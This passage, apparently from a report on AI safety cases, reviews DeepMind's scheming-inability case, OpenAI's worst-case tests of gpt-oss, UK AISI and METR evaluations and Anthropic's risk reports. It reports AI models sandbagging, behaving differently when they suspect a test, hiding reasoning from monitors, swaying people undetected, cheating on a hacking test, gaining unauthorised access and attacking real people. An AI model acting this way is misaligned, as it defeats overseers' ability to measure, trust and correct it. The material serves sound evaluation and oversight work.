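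Turning these judgements into one overall probability is much harder. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with only seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. With 95% confidence in each, the total would be about 70% if the doubts were independent, and could be as low as 65% if they weren't. A full safety case has many more components. These totals may be too low, since a claim can be true even if one argument for it fails, and a case with several separate lines of support would have a higher total. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the totals only for comparisons, such as deciding which part of a case most needs work. In one set of interviews, 13 out of 19 practitioners had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence, and only one had a positive view.

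Barrett and colleagues also asked 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to estimate how likely various defeaters were to hold up. The copies estimated a 67% chance that developers have incentives not to shut a model down, and repeated runs differed by only about six points. This consistency is not very reassuring, because copies of one model can share the same mistake.

### Three rounds of criticism

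People who write a safety case for their own model want to reach a particular answer, so they engage in what psychologists call motivated reasoning. Barrett and colleagues would let the developer's team make the strongest argument for safety that it can and then have other people look for flaws, rather than try to train the team not to reason this way.

The company first chooses a team with varied expertise. For a case about cyberattacks, that means at least security experts, safety engineers and AI specialists. The team then holds regular sessions to attack its own argument. In one technique, the pre-mortem, members suppose that the safety case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was. Next, the company appoints internal challengers who know the subject but didn't help build the case. Finally, outsiders such as testing organisations, government agencies or independent researchers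 challenge it. The team revises the case after each round and records any doubts it can't resolve.

Internal challengers can more easily find out that the monitor's logs have gaps, while outsiders are less likely to share the company's assumptions. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. This is one participant's explanation, but the example is striking because the system's builders had strong reasons to want to find that flaw themselves.

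Barrett and colleagues compare the process to a trial, in which the biases of opposing lawyers largely cancel out. The experiment with law students described earlier gives some reason to doubt this, since opposing advocates made lopsided facts look more evenly balanced than they were. Another danger is that the revisions improve only the document. If challengers object that nobody can reverse a leak of hospital records, the developer could reduce the risk by keeping Brindle away from such records. But it could also answer the objection on paper by rewording the main claim to cover only reversible harm, which would leave the hospital no safer.

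Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering a defeater should restore people's earlier confidence or increase it. Bayes' rule suggests that this depends on whether they had already allowed for the doubt. Suppose one executive is 80% confident that the monitor can handle Brindle's own commands, having never considered that the planted commands might be too crude. A challenger points this out, and the executive's confidence falls to 60%. The engineers then run a test with commands that Brindle wrote, which a good monitor would pass 95% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. The monitor passes, and the executive's confidence rises to 78%, almost back to where it started. A second executive, who had worried about crude commands all along and so began at 60%, also ends at 78%, which is 18 points above the starting point.

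The quality of the answer matters too. If the developer replies only with a paragraph explaining why the planted commands are realistic, and could have written much the same paragraph about a bad monitor, both executives should stay close to 60%. How easily the challengers found the problem also matters. If they found 20 serious flaws in a week and the developer fixed them all, there are probably more.

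### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to do this, so a model lacking either one would be safe in this respect. The abilities were stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings. DeepMind used five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness to argue that Gemini lacked both.

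*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) used Assurance 2.0 to review this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had limited contact with DeepMind, unlike METR's contact with Anthropic when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end.

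Following Leveson's advice, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and they were open about this slant. Bloomfield also co-created the method and had some interest in showing that it worked. But the reviewers also praised DeepMind for explaining its argument clearly, designing thoughtful tests and publishing them. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when deciding to release Gemini or had published it only as research, and they judged it by the standards for a release decision. If it was only research, many of its gaps are less serious.

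Some gaps concerned what the case covered. DeepMind's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which is much broader than a claim about scheming. DeepMind didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The case applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.

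The reviewers found that DeepMind had not properly supported its claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind said "threat modelling and examples" supported the claim, but the reviewers found only a short analogy. The analogy also assumes that companies will watch AI systems as closely as they watch people. DeepMind had acknowledged that they might not, since close oversight costs money and an AI system can produce more code than people can review.

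The claim about situational awareness had a similar problem. DeepMind cited two works as evidence of expert consensus that severe harm requires at least a basic level of it. The reviewers thought the literature showed that situational awareness matters for safety, but not that this level was the right minimum. One of the works also described ways for AI systems to go wrong without any situational awareness.

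### What the historical examples show

The reviewers challenged the premise about oversight by looking for people who had caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

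One counter-example is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen, and CrowdStrike is one under the reviewers' definition. Knight Capital isn't, because its loss was less than half of their $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to make a harmful change look ordinary. CrowdStrike shows that a company's checks can miss a disastrous change even when nobody is trying to hide it. This suggests that disguising such a change might not take exceptional skill, but it doesn't show how much skill it would take.

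The reviewers also briefly mention Société Générale, the French bank that lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 because of a trader's unauthorised bets. This example is closer to scheming because the trader acted deliberately, and the loss was well above the threshold. But the trader concealed the bets, so a defender of DeepMind's case could use the example to argue that severe harm does require stealth. The dispute would then be about whether the trader's stealth was exceptional.

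In one scenario the reviewers imagined, an engineer gives a coding agent access to important systems, and the agent proposes a change that passes the automated checks. A human approves it without noticing that it makes a failure more likely, and the change later brings down cloud services for airlines and hospitals. The agent needs neither stealth nor situational awareness to cause this outage. The scenario is therefore a reasonable objection to DeepMind's broad main claim, but it doesn't show that a model could scheme successfully.

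### Weighing the tests

Two of the reviewers formally weighed DeepMind's test results using the reasoning behind likelihood ratios. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities as the tests measured them, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack them in real use. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests depended on the model realising that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers thought the 11 tests amounted to about three distinct ones. They also thought only two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support.

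The two reviewers found that the exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs "were not directly useful". The overlap between tests helps explain why. If each reassuring result doubled the odds that Gemini lacked situational awareness, 11 independent results would multiply the odds by 2,048, but 11 overlapping results equivalent to three independent ones would multiply them by 8. The right figure depends on whether the tests are really different and whether they resemble real use. Both points were in dispute, so the reviewers gave verbal ratings instead of numbers.

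### The counter-cases and DeepMind's response

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which argued only that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion that Gemini couldn't cause severe harm. A company that requires proof of safety should take these arguments seriously, but they are much weaker than evidence of danger.

One counter-case attacked the reliance on tests because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model performs badly to hide what it can do. The reviewers also noted that safety engineers often want the probability of a catastrophic failure to be around one in a billion, which nobody can establish by testing a system from the outside. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. This is a fair point about how little a few tests can establish, but no developer could meet that standard by testing alone, so it doesn't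 help executives tell a good set of tests from a bad one.

Another counter-case was that human oversight was too weak for the argument to rely on it so heavily. People get tired, trust automated systems too readily and can be persuaded. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. The remaining counter-case was that testing a model is not enough if nobody checks the company, which might change the model after the tests, for example, or weaken its oversight to save money.

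The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already identified half of them. But DeepMind hadn't estimated how much risk they posed or explained why that risk was acceptable. A developer can therefore be candid about the weaknesses in its safety case and still leave executives unsure what to do about them.

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. The reviewers understood that it had made its main claim broad on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. But the broad claim makes the case depend even more on that assumption, for which DeepMind had offered little evidence.

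It is hard to say how much Assurance 2.0 contributed to the review, because no second team reviewed the same safety case without it. The reviewers had already noticed many of the problems when they first read the case, before the structured analysis, and those with more relevant experience noticed more. During the structured analysis, they also neglected some good points from that first reading, such as the objection that DeepMind had examined whether Gemini could scheme but not whether it was inclined to.

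The review also came too late to affect the release. It appeared almost a year after the safety case, and DeepMind had expected the safety case's conclusion to hold for Gemini's immediate successors for about four months. To get this kind of criticism before a release, a company would have to involve the reviewers while it was still developing the model.

### Starting before the model exists

Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the practice. In established industries, work on a safety case starts early in development and continues until the system is retired. Most AI safety cases focus on the decision to deploy a finished model, and their argument for its safety is that tests have not revealed dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made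 throughout their development. Bird-strike testing is only one of many steps.

For Brindle, a fuller safety case would describe what the developer did during training to discourage the misuse of passwords, who can change the monitor, and which changes to the model would require a new assessment. The comparison with engines is limited, because an engineer can usually explain why a turbine blade has its shape, but Brindle's developer may have no idea why it took the administrator's password. Brindle's training records would therefore reveal less about its safety than design records reveal about an engine's. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will probably be difficult to apply to AI.

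The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms what its authors already believed. This defends the ideal well, but it doesn't show that a company in a hurry to release a model would meet it. The Nimrod's safety case became a paperwork exercise even though it came from an industry with decades of experience in safety engineering.

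## Worst-case capability tests and neutral estimates

Like many other safety cases, Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini rested on claims about what the model could not do. Such claims depend heavily on how well testers elicit the model's capabilities.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied gpt-oss, a model that their employer, OpenAI, released in August 2025. The released version scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The researchers then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and it scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%.

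Both scores are correct. The zero measures what people get if they type in a question and accept the refusal, while the higher score measures what a skilled attacker could get after changing the model. Similarly, the neutral testers' finding that Brindle misuses passwords in 0.3% of ordinary tasks would still be correct if the worst-case team raised the rate to 40% with tasks designed to elicit misuse.

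### When an upper bound settles the matter

An upper bound on a model's capability is the most that anyone could get it to do. If that bound is below a capability threshold, it supports release on that point, even if the company doesn't know exactly how capable the model is. If the bound is above the threshold, the model's actual capability could still be on either side, so the bound doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

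Because outsiders may later find better methods, testers have to add an allowance to their best result so far. Suppose Brindle's developer sets a threshold of 60 points on a test of breaking into servers and thinks that better methods could add up to 15:

| Best score so far | Upper bound | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | Brindle is below the threshold |
| 50 | 65 | Brindle could be on either side |
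| 65 | 80 | Brindle has reached the threshold |

If the best score is 50, the company can test harder, which may raise the score but should also shrink the allowance. If it has to decide immediately, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. If Brindle scores 65, it has the ability, but harm still depends on whether attackers would put in as much effort as the testers and whether safeguards would stop them.

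The allowance for further improvement is the easiest part of the estimate to slant. If Brindle's best score is 50, a developer who allows 5 points can report that it is safely below the threshold, while a worst-case team that allows 30 can report that it may be far above. A developer could partly settle the disagreement by checking how much outsiders improved on its scores for earlier models.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

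The weights of gpt-oss (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are public, so anyone can download and alter the model, and OpenAI can't take it back. Testing only the released version would therefore have revealed little about misuse. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They took this attacker's role and trained copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They left out self-improvement, OpenAI's other main risk category, because they thought the model was far from the threshold.

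They compared the strengthened copies with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. They also compared them with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three Chinese open-weight models that attackers could already download.

In biology, the strengthened gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. In hacking, it scored below o3 on every test. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

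The argument for release was that even a strengthened gpt-oss is roughly no more capable than o3, and that o3 is below High. Any mistake in OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3 therefore carries over to gpt-oss. The argument is weaker for biology, where the two models were close and OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High. A few more points from better elicitation might have mattered there. In hacking, OpenAI considered o3 to be well below High, so the same error would have mattered less.

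The extra training barely improved the hacking scores, which could mean that gpt-oss was near its limit or that the training was poor. Wallace and colleagues tried other ways of raising the scores, and none added more than four percentage points. Many of the failures they saw were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches, which supports the view that gpt-oss was near its limit. But they admit that they had little training data and that their software set-up was simpler than some that other researchers had found helpful. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level contest puzzles. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

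Wallace and colleagues erred on the side of caution when they compared gpt-oss with the Chinese models. They gave only gpt-oss the extra training, so they probably overstated how much it would add to what attackers already had. If they still found that gpt-oss added little, that finding is stronger than it would be after a fair comparison.

These researchers' task was to make the model as dangerous as they could, not to argue against its release. They worked for the company that planned to release it, which gave them a reason to stop trying early. Outside review gave some protection against this. OpenAI asked the computer scientist Daniel Kang, SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to comment on the method. According to OpenAI's gpt-oss model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting,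 but declined to apply one further elicitation technique to every test because partial experiments had suggested little gain.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to attackers but did not significantly advance them. They report that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". They did not try to make the final judgement of risk, which also had to account for threats and safeguards.

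They also warn against relying only on how much capability each release adds. If every new open-weight model is 3 points more capable than the last, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but ten releases will add 30 points. A company therefore needs to compare its model with a fixed threshold as well as with competitors' models.

A bound on an open-weight model's capabilities also has to hold for as long as people keep copies of the model. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. Thirteen months later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical. Astra is a different and much stronger model than gpt-oss, so this doesn't refute the bound on gpt-oss. But attackers in 2026 may have better methods for improving gpt-oss than OpenAI had in 2025. They may also have less reason to improve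 it, since they can download stronger models.

### Looking for the worst a model will do

The gpt-oss study tested what a model can do. Setting an upper limit on what a model will do is harder, because a model that can sabotage its developer's work may not do so during the test.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of sabotage in GPT-5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release. Each model acted as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and had opportunities to undermine safety research. Another AI model, instructed to look specifically for misaligned behaviour, ran the simulation and played the user and the computer system. It could rewind the conversation and try another approach if the model under test refused or suspected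 a test.

The search found no confirmed sabotage. An automatic grader flagged some transcripts, but every flag that people checked was a mistake. Because the instructions were to find trouble, this is fairly strong evidence against sabotage, but it doesn't put an upper bound on the risk. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident that nobody would catch it. In UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, the same researchers call for methods that search harder for failures while staying realistic.

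The instruction to find trouble also distorted some of the measurements. In scenarios meant to involve ordinary research, the AI running the simulation sometimes made a harmless task look suspicious. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve pupils' homework instead of helping pupils learn, and the models being tested sometimes refused. The researchers had to remove the instruction from some scenarios to measure how often models refuse normal work. An instruction that helps testers find rare failures can distort an estimate of ordinary behaviour, so a company should run a separate test for each purpose.

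### Time horizons

The best-known neutral estimates of AI ability are METR's time horizons. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which it should succeed half the time. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the curve as:

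*log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)*

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, α reflects the AI's ability, and β is how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* that makes the right-hand side zero.

People with different aims need different points on this curve. Suppose Brindle has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and β is 0.6 (using natural logarithms on the left). A customer who wants Brindle to succeed 80% of the time should give it tasks of about 48 minutes or less. But Brindle would also complete 10% of tasks that take a person about 50 hours, and an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts at such a task would have an 88% chance of at least one success. The 4-hour figure is a fair summary of Brindle's ability, but it is not the limit of what Brindle can do.

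In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because models could solve almost all of the old ones. The old tasks mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to a February progress report (METR, 2026). When a model passes nearly every task, testers can't tell whether its abilities are slightly or far beyond the hardest one.

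This makes estimates very uncertain. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a company had set a threshold at 40 hours, Opus 4.6 would have fallen below it on the central estimate, but the interval would have left open whether it really was below. Even 66 hours wouldn't be the upper bound a worst-case test needs, because the interval mostly reflects the limited number of tasks and attempts, not what a better-equipped attacker might get the model to do.

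The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four people attempt each task, and that it used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks where it had no valid measurement. METR (2026) suggested in March that correcting for noise in these times could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would instead raise horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

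The doubling time is much more stable, changing by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. It is useful for predicting when a company will need stronger safeguards, but less useful for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. Equal multiples also don't represent equal progress. On METR's older tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

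Time horizons are also a poor guide to work that a computer can't mark. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Some newer models reached what METR called "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A threshold for automating AI research depends heavily on this kind of judgement, so a long time horizon on software tasks doesn't show that a model has crossed it.

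METR addressed that question more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders have good reason to trust METR's motives more than Anthropic's, but they can't check much of METR's reasoning.

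### Models that suspect a test

A neutral test of behaviour relies on the model acting as it would with a real customer. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reason to doubt that models do. In one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the earlier study by Souly and colleagues, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 17% of cases when it could reason before answering, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36%. The tests differed, so these figures don't measure the trend precisely.

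Counting such remarks may also become less reliable. UK AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

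A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for a release decision only if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic looked for signs of this suspicion inside Mythos 5.2, and in 43% of audit transcripts it found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

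The missing information could change the estimate substantially. The neutral testers saw Brindle misuse a password in 6 of 2,000 tasks, a rate of 0.3%. Suppose it suspected a test in 43% of those tasks and behaved perfectly whenever it did. All six failures would then come from the other 1,140 tasks, and the failure rate when it didn't suspect a test would be about 0.5%. If it suspected a test in 96% of tasks, the failures would come from only 80 tasks, and that rate could be 7.5%, or 25 times the original estimate. If suspicion made no difference to its behaviour, 0.3% would still be the best estimate. The testers could narrow this range by comparing Brindle's behaviour in tests it recognises with its behaviour in tests it doesn't.

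Models probably find it harder to recognise a test when the task is ordinary than when it is dangerous. When Souly and colleagues ran real programming jobs through their simulation, even the best model could tell simulated jobs from real ones only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios because the tasks were unusual. This matters less if the same tasks would also make a model suspicious in real use.

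A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens a clean result more than a bad one. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer who dismisses the worst-case team's log because Brindle "knew it was a test" would need to show that Brindle can reliably distinguish tests from real use.

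Tests can also overstate what a model can do if the model cheats. In an investigation of cheating, UK AISI describes a model given a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a faulty set-up. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. The institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. A score inflated by cheating is a bad estimate of hacking skill, but the cheating is worth reporting to the people who decide on release.

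### The reasonable worst case

British emergency planners have long used, and had to explain, a "reasonable worst case". This is the worst plausible version of an emergency, excluding highly unlikely variations. They use it to prepare, for example by deciding how many hospital beds or how much protective equipment the country might need.

A worst-case estimate is easy to mistake for a forecast. In July 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, the British government published a planning figure of up to 65,000 deaths, which soon appeared in headlines. The virus killed 457 people in the United Kingdom by the following March. The figure would have been about 140 times too high as a forecast, but it was defensible for planning because nobody knew in July how deadly the virus would be, and hospitals couldn't wait to find out.

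A reasonable worst case isn't an upper bound either. The government's 2017 National Risk Register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza, but only up to 100 from an outbreak of a new infectious disease. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom. Planners had not imagined that another kind of disease could be nearly as bad as a severe influenza pandemic.

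The Covid-19 Inquiry criticised this approach in its first report, in July 2024, finding that the government had relied too heavily on single worst-case scenarios. The government had planned mainly to cope with an influenza pandemic and had given too little thought to preventing a disease from spreading. The Inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios and considering ways to prevent or reduce the harm. A company could make the same mistake if its worst-case team spends three months on one alarming scenario about stolen passwords.

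The difference between a bound and a forecast can change a release decision. Suppose Brindle has 10,000 customers, and the worst-case team finds that an expert using Brindle can break into 5% of servers like those the customers run. If attackers tried every customer, they would break into 500, which is the upper bound. But if the company expects only 20 people to have the skill and motivation, and each to try 10 customers, its forecast is 10 break-ins. If those people shared their methods and this raised the number of attackers to 400, the forecast would rise to 200.

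The executives should weigh the forecast, and their uncertainty about it, against the benefits of releasing Brindle. The worst-case team's figure of 500 break-ins is more useful for deciding how many people should be on call and how quickly the company must be able to shut Brindle down. The executives would be misreading that team's report if they withheld Brindle because they expected 500 break-ins, but they should still prepare for more than 10.

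## Anthropic's risk reports and what their reviewers changed

Brindle's three documents are invented, but Anthropic has published real risk reports since October 2025, along with reviews that dispute parts of them. No other developer has as full a public record of both its own argument and criticism of it.

Anthropic asked METR and an internal group, the Alignment Stress-Testing Team, how confident they were in its conclusions. It didn't tell any of these reviewers to argue the worst case, so despite the internal team's name, both groups were closer to neutral reviewers than to a worst-case team. The internal reviewers do, however, work for the company they were judging.

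### The pilot of October 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) present the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for a document that company policy would require for more capable models. The report assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4, which was already on sale, would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible.

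The argument rested on three claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Anthropic then examined nine ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as planting flaws in code or corrupting its successors' training data.

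The stress-testing team had the same information as the team that wrote the report. It checked the report's facts and redid some of the analysis. The pilot's lead author describes this work in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* as "basically writing a critique". Anthropic also gave an unredacted draft to METR, which had no financial relationship with the company, and asked it to comment publicly on the argument and on whether the redactions were appropriate. Both reviewers agreed with the risk level but questioned some of the reasoning.

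METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades each claim separately for its evidence, its reasoning and whether METR agrees with it. METR agreed with the claim about complex tasks and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection concerned hidden motives. Anthropic had argued that a deceptive model would have to plan its deception without written reasoning, which was very unlikely given its limited abilities. METR replied that concealment might be a simple habit that needed no written planning, especially if training had penalised the model for writing such thoughts down, and that Opus 4 might recognise a test without mentioning it. METR thought both possibilities were unlikely in a model with such limited abilities.

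METR probably contributed most by asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had put no direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nobody could have found this mistake by reading the report alone. METR also planned to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had done only one interview by the time it published.

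An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version lists 3 and 9. Some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic resolved more of the original ones than these totals suggest. It did so mostly by describing the existing situation more clearly, and Anthropic (2025) says its later edits focused on this "rather than introducing new safeguards". However, Bowman and colleagues credit the exercise with supporting changes to training that were meant to make models' reasoning easier to monitor. They largely agreed with the reviews and thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements.

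### Accepting a conclusion but not the argument for it

Anthropic planned to publish its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 shortly after launching the model, so the outside review again came too late to affect the release. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the version it received on March 3, 2026, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was less satisfied with the argument than it had been in October. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests, but METR gave its own view of that claim as "uncertain". The model might recognise artificial tests, and other testing had found minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment missed. METR also found very little evidence, mainly a small survey of Anthropic's employees, for an upper bound on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself.

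METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and dropped or downgraded some objections because of the answers, which readers of the public report can't see. In one answer, Anthropic said that an experiment on whether the model could carry out secret side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model's true score was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

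METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is evidence, but a company can't have it before a release. Its strength also depends on how likely people are to notice an incident. If they would notice 90% of major incidents, hearing of none multiplies the odds that none happened by 10, compared with about 1.4 if they would notice only 30%.

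Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a test in January. Anthropic didn't discover this until August. The incident happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use. But METR had recommended in the pilot review that Anthropic put more effort into finding and recording incidents, so that its statements that it had found none would carry more weight.

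METR's next review, in May, was harsher. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first to cover all the company's models and four kinds of risk. One was that AI could automate research and development, causing technology to advance dangerously fast. Anthropic rated this risk very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objected that the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

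METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and limited choice of answers, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The miscount matters less than the sample size. Even if all 16 had answered "no" and had been a random sample of the staff, as many as 17% of all staff could plausibly have thought otherwise. With 15 answers, the figure is 18%. But the mistake suggests that nobody had carefully checked a small table on which an important rating depended. More seriously, METR objected to the argument itself, because Anthropic had considered only whether AI could fully automate research, and AI might speed research up dangerously well before that.

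METR wrote that it would probably disagree with the rating if it had to rely solely on the evidence in the original report. It agreed only because of evidence that had appeared since the release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field.

These two judgements are compatible, because a claim can be true even if one argument for it is bad. Suppose the executives deciding about Brindle begin with a 10% chance of a serious flaw. The developer offers a favourable staff survey, but 90% of sound models and 80% of flawed ones would get the same result, so the chance of a flaw falls only to 9%. Outside testers then run a test that 95% of sound models and 10% of flawed ones would pass. Brindle passes, and the chance falls to about 1%. The executives can agree with the developer that the risk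 is low, but almost all of their added confidence comes from the outside test.

Executives in this position should redo their estimate without the rejected argument. If it is still about 1%, they can release Brindle, but they should record that the decision rests on the outside test. Otherwise the developer may reuse the survey for the next model, when there is no outside test to make up for its weakness. If the outside test hasn't happened yet, their estimate is still 9%, and they should wait for the test. They shouldn't assume that the evidence will turn up later, as it did for Opus 4.6. The good outcome in that case doesn't show that the February argument was adequate when Anthropic made it.

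### The ratings of August 2026

Anthropic's view of its newer models had already become a little less favourable in the spring. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it thought would be unacceptable for more capable models. In August it published a new report of 186 pages, covering events up to July 15, and several ratings rose:

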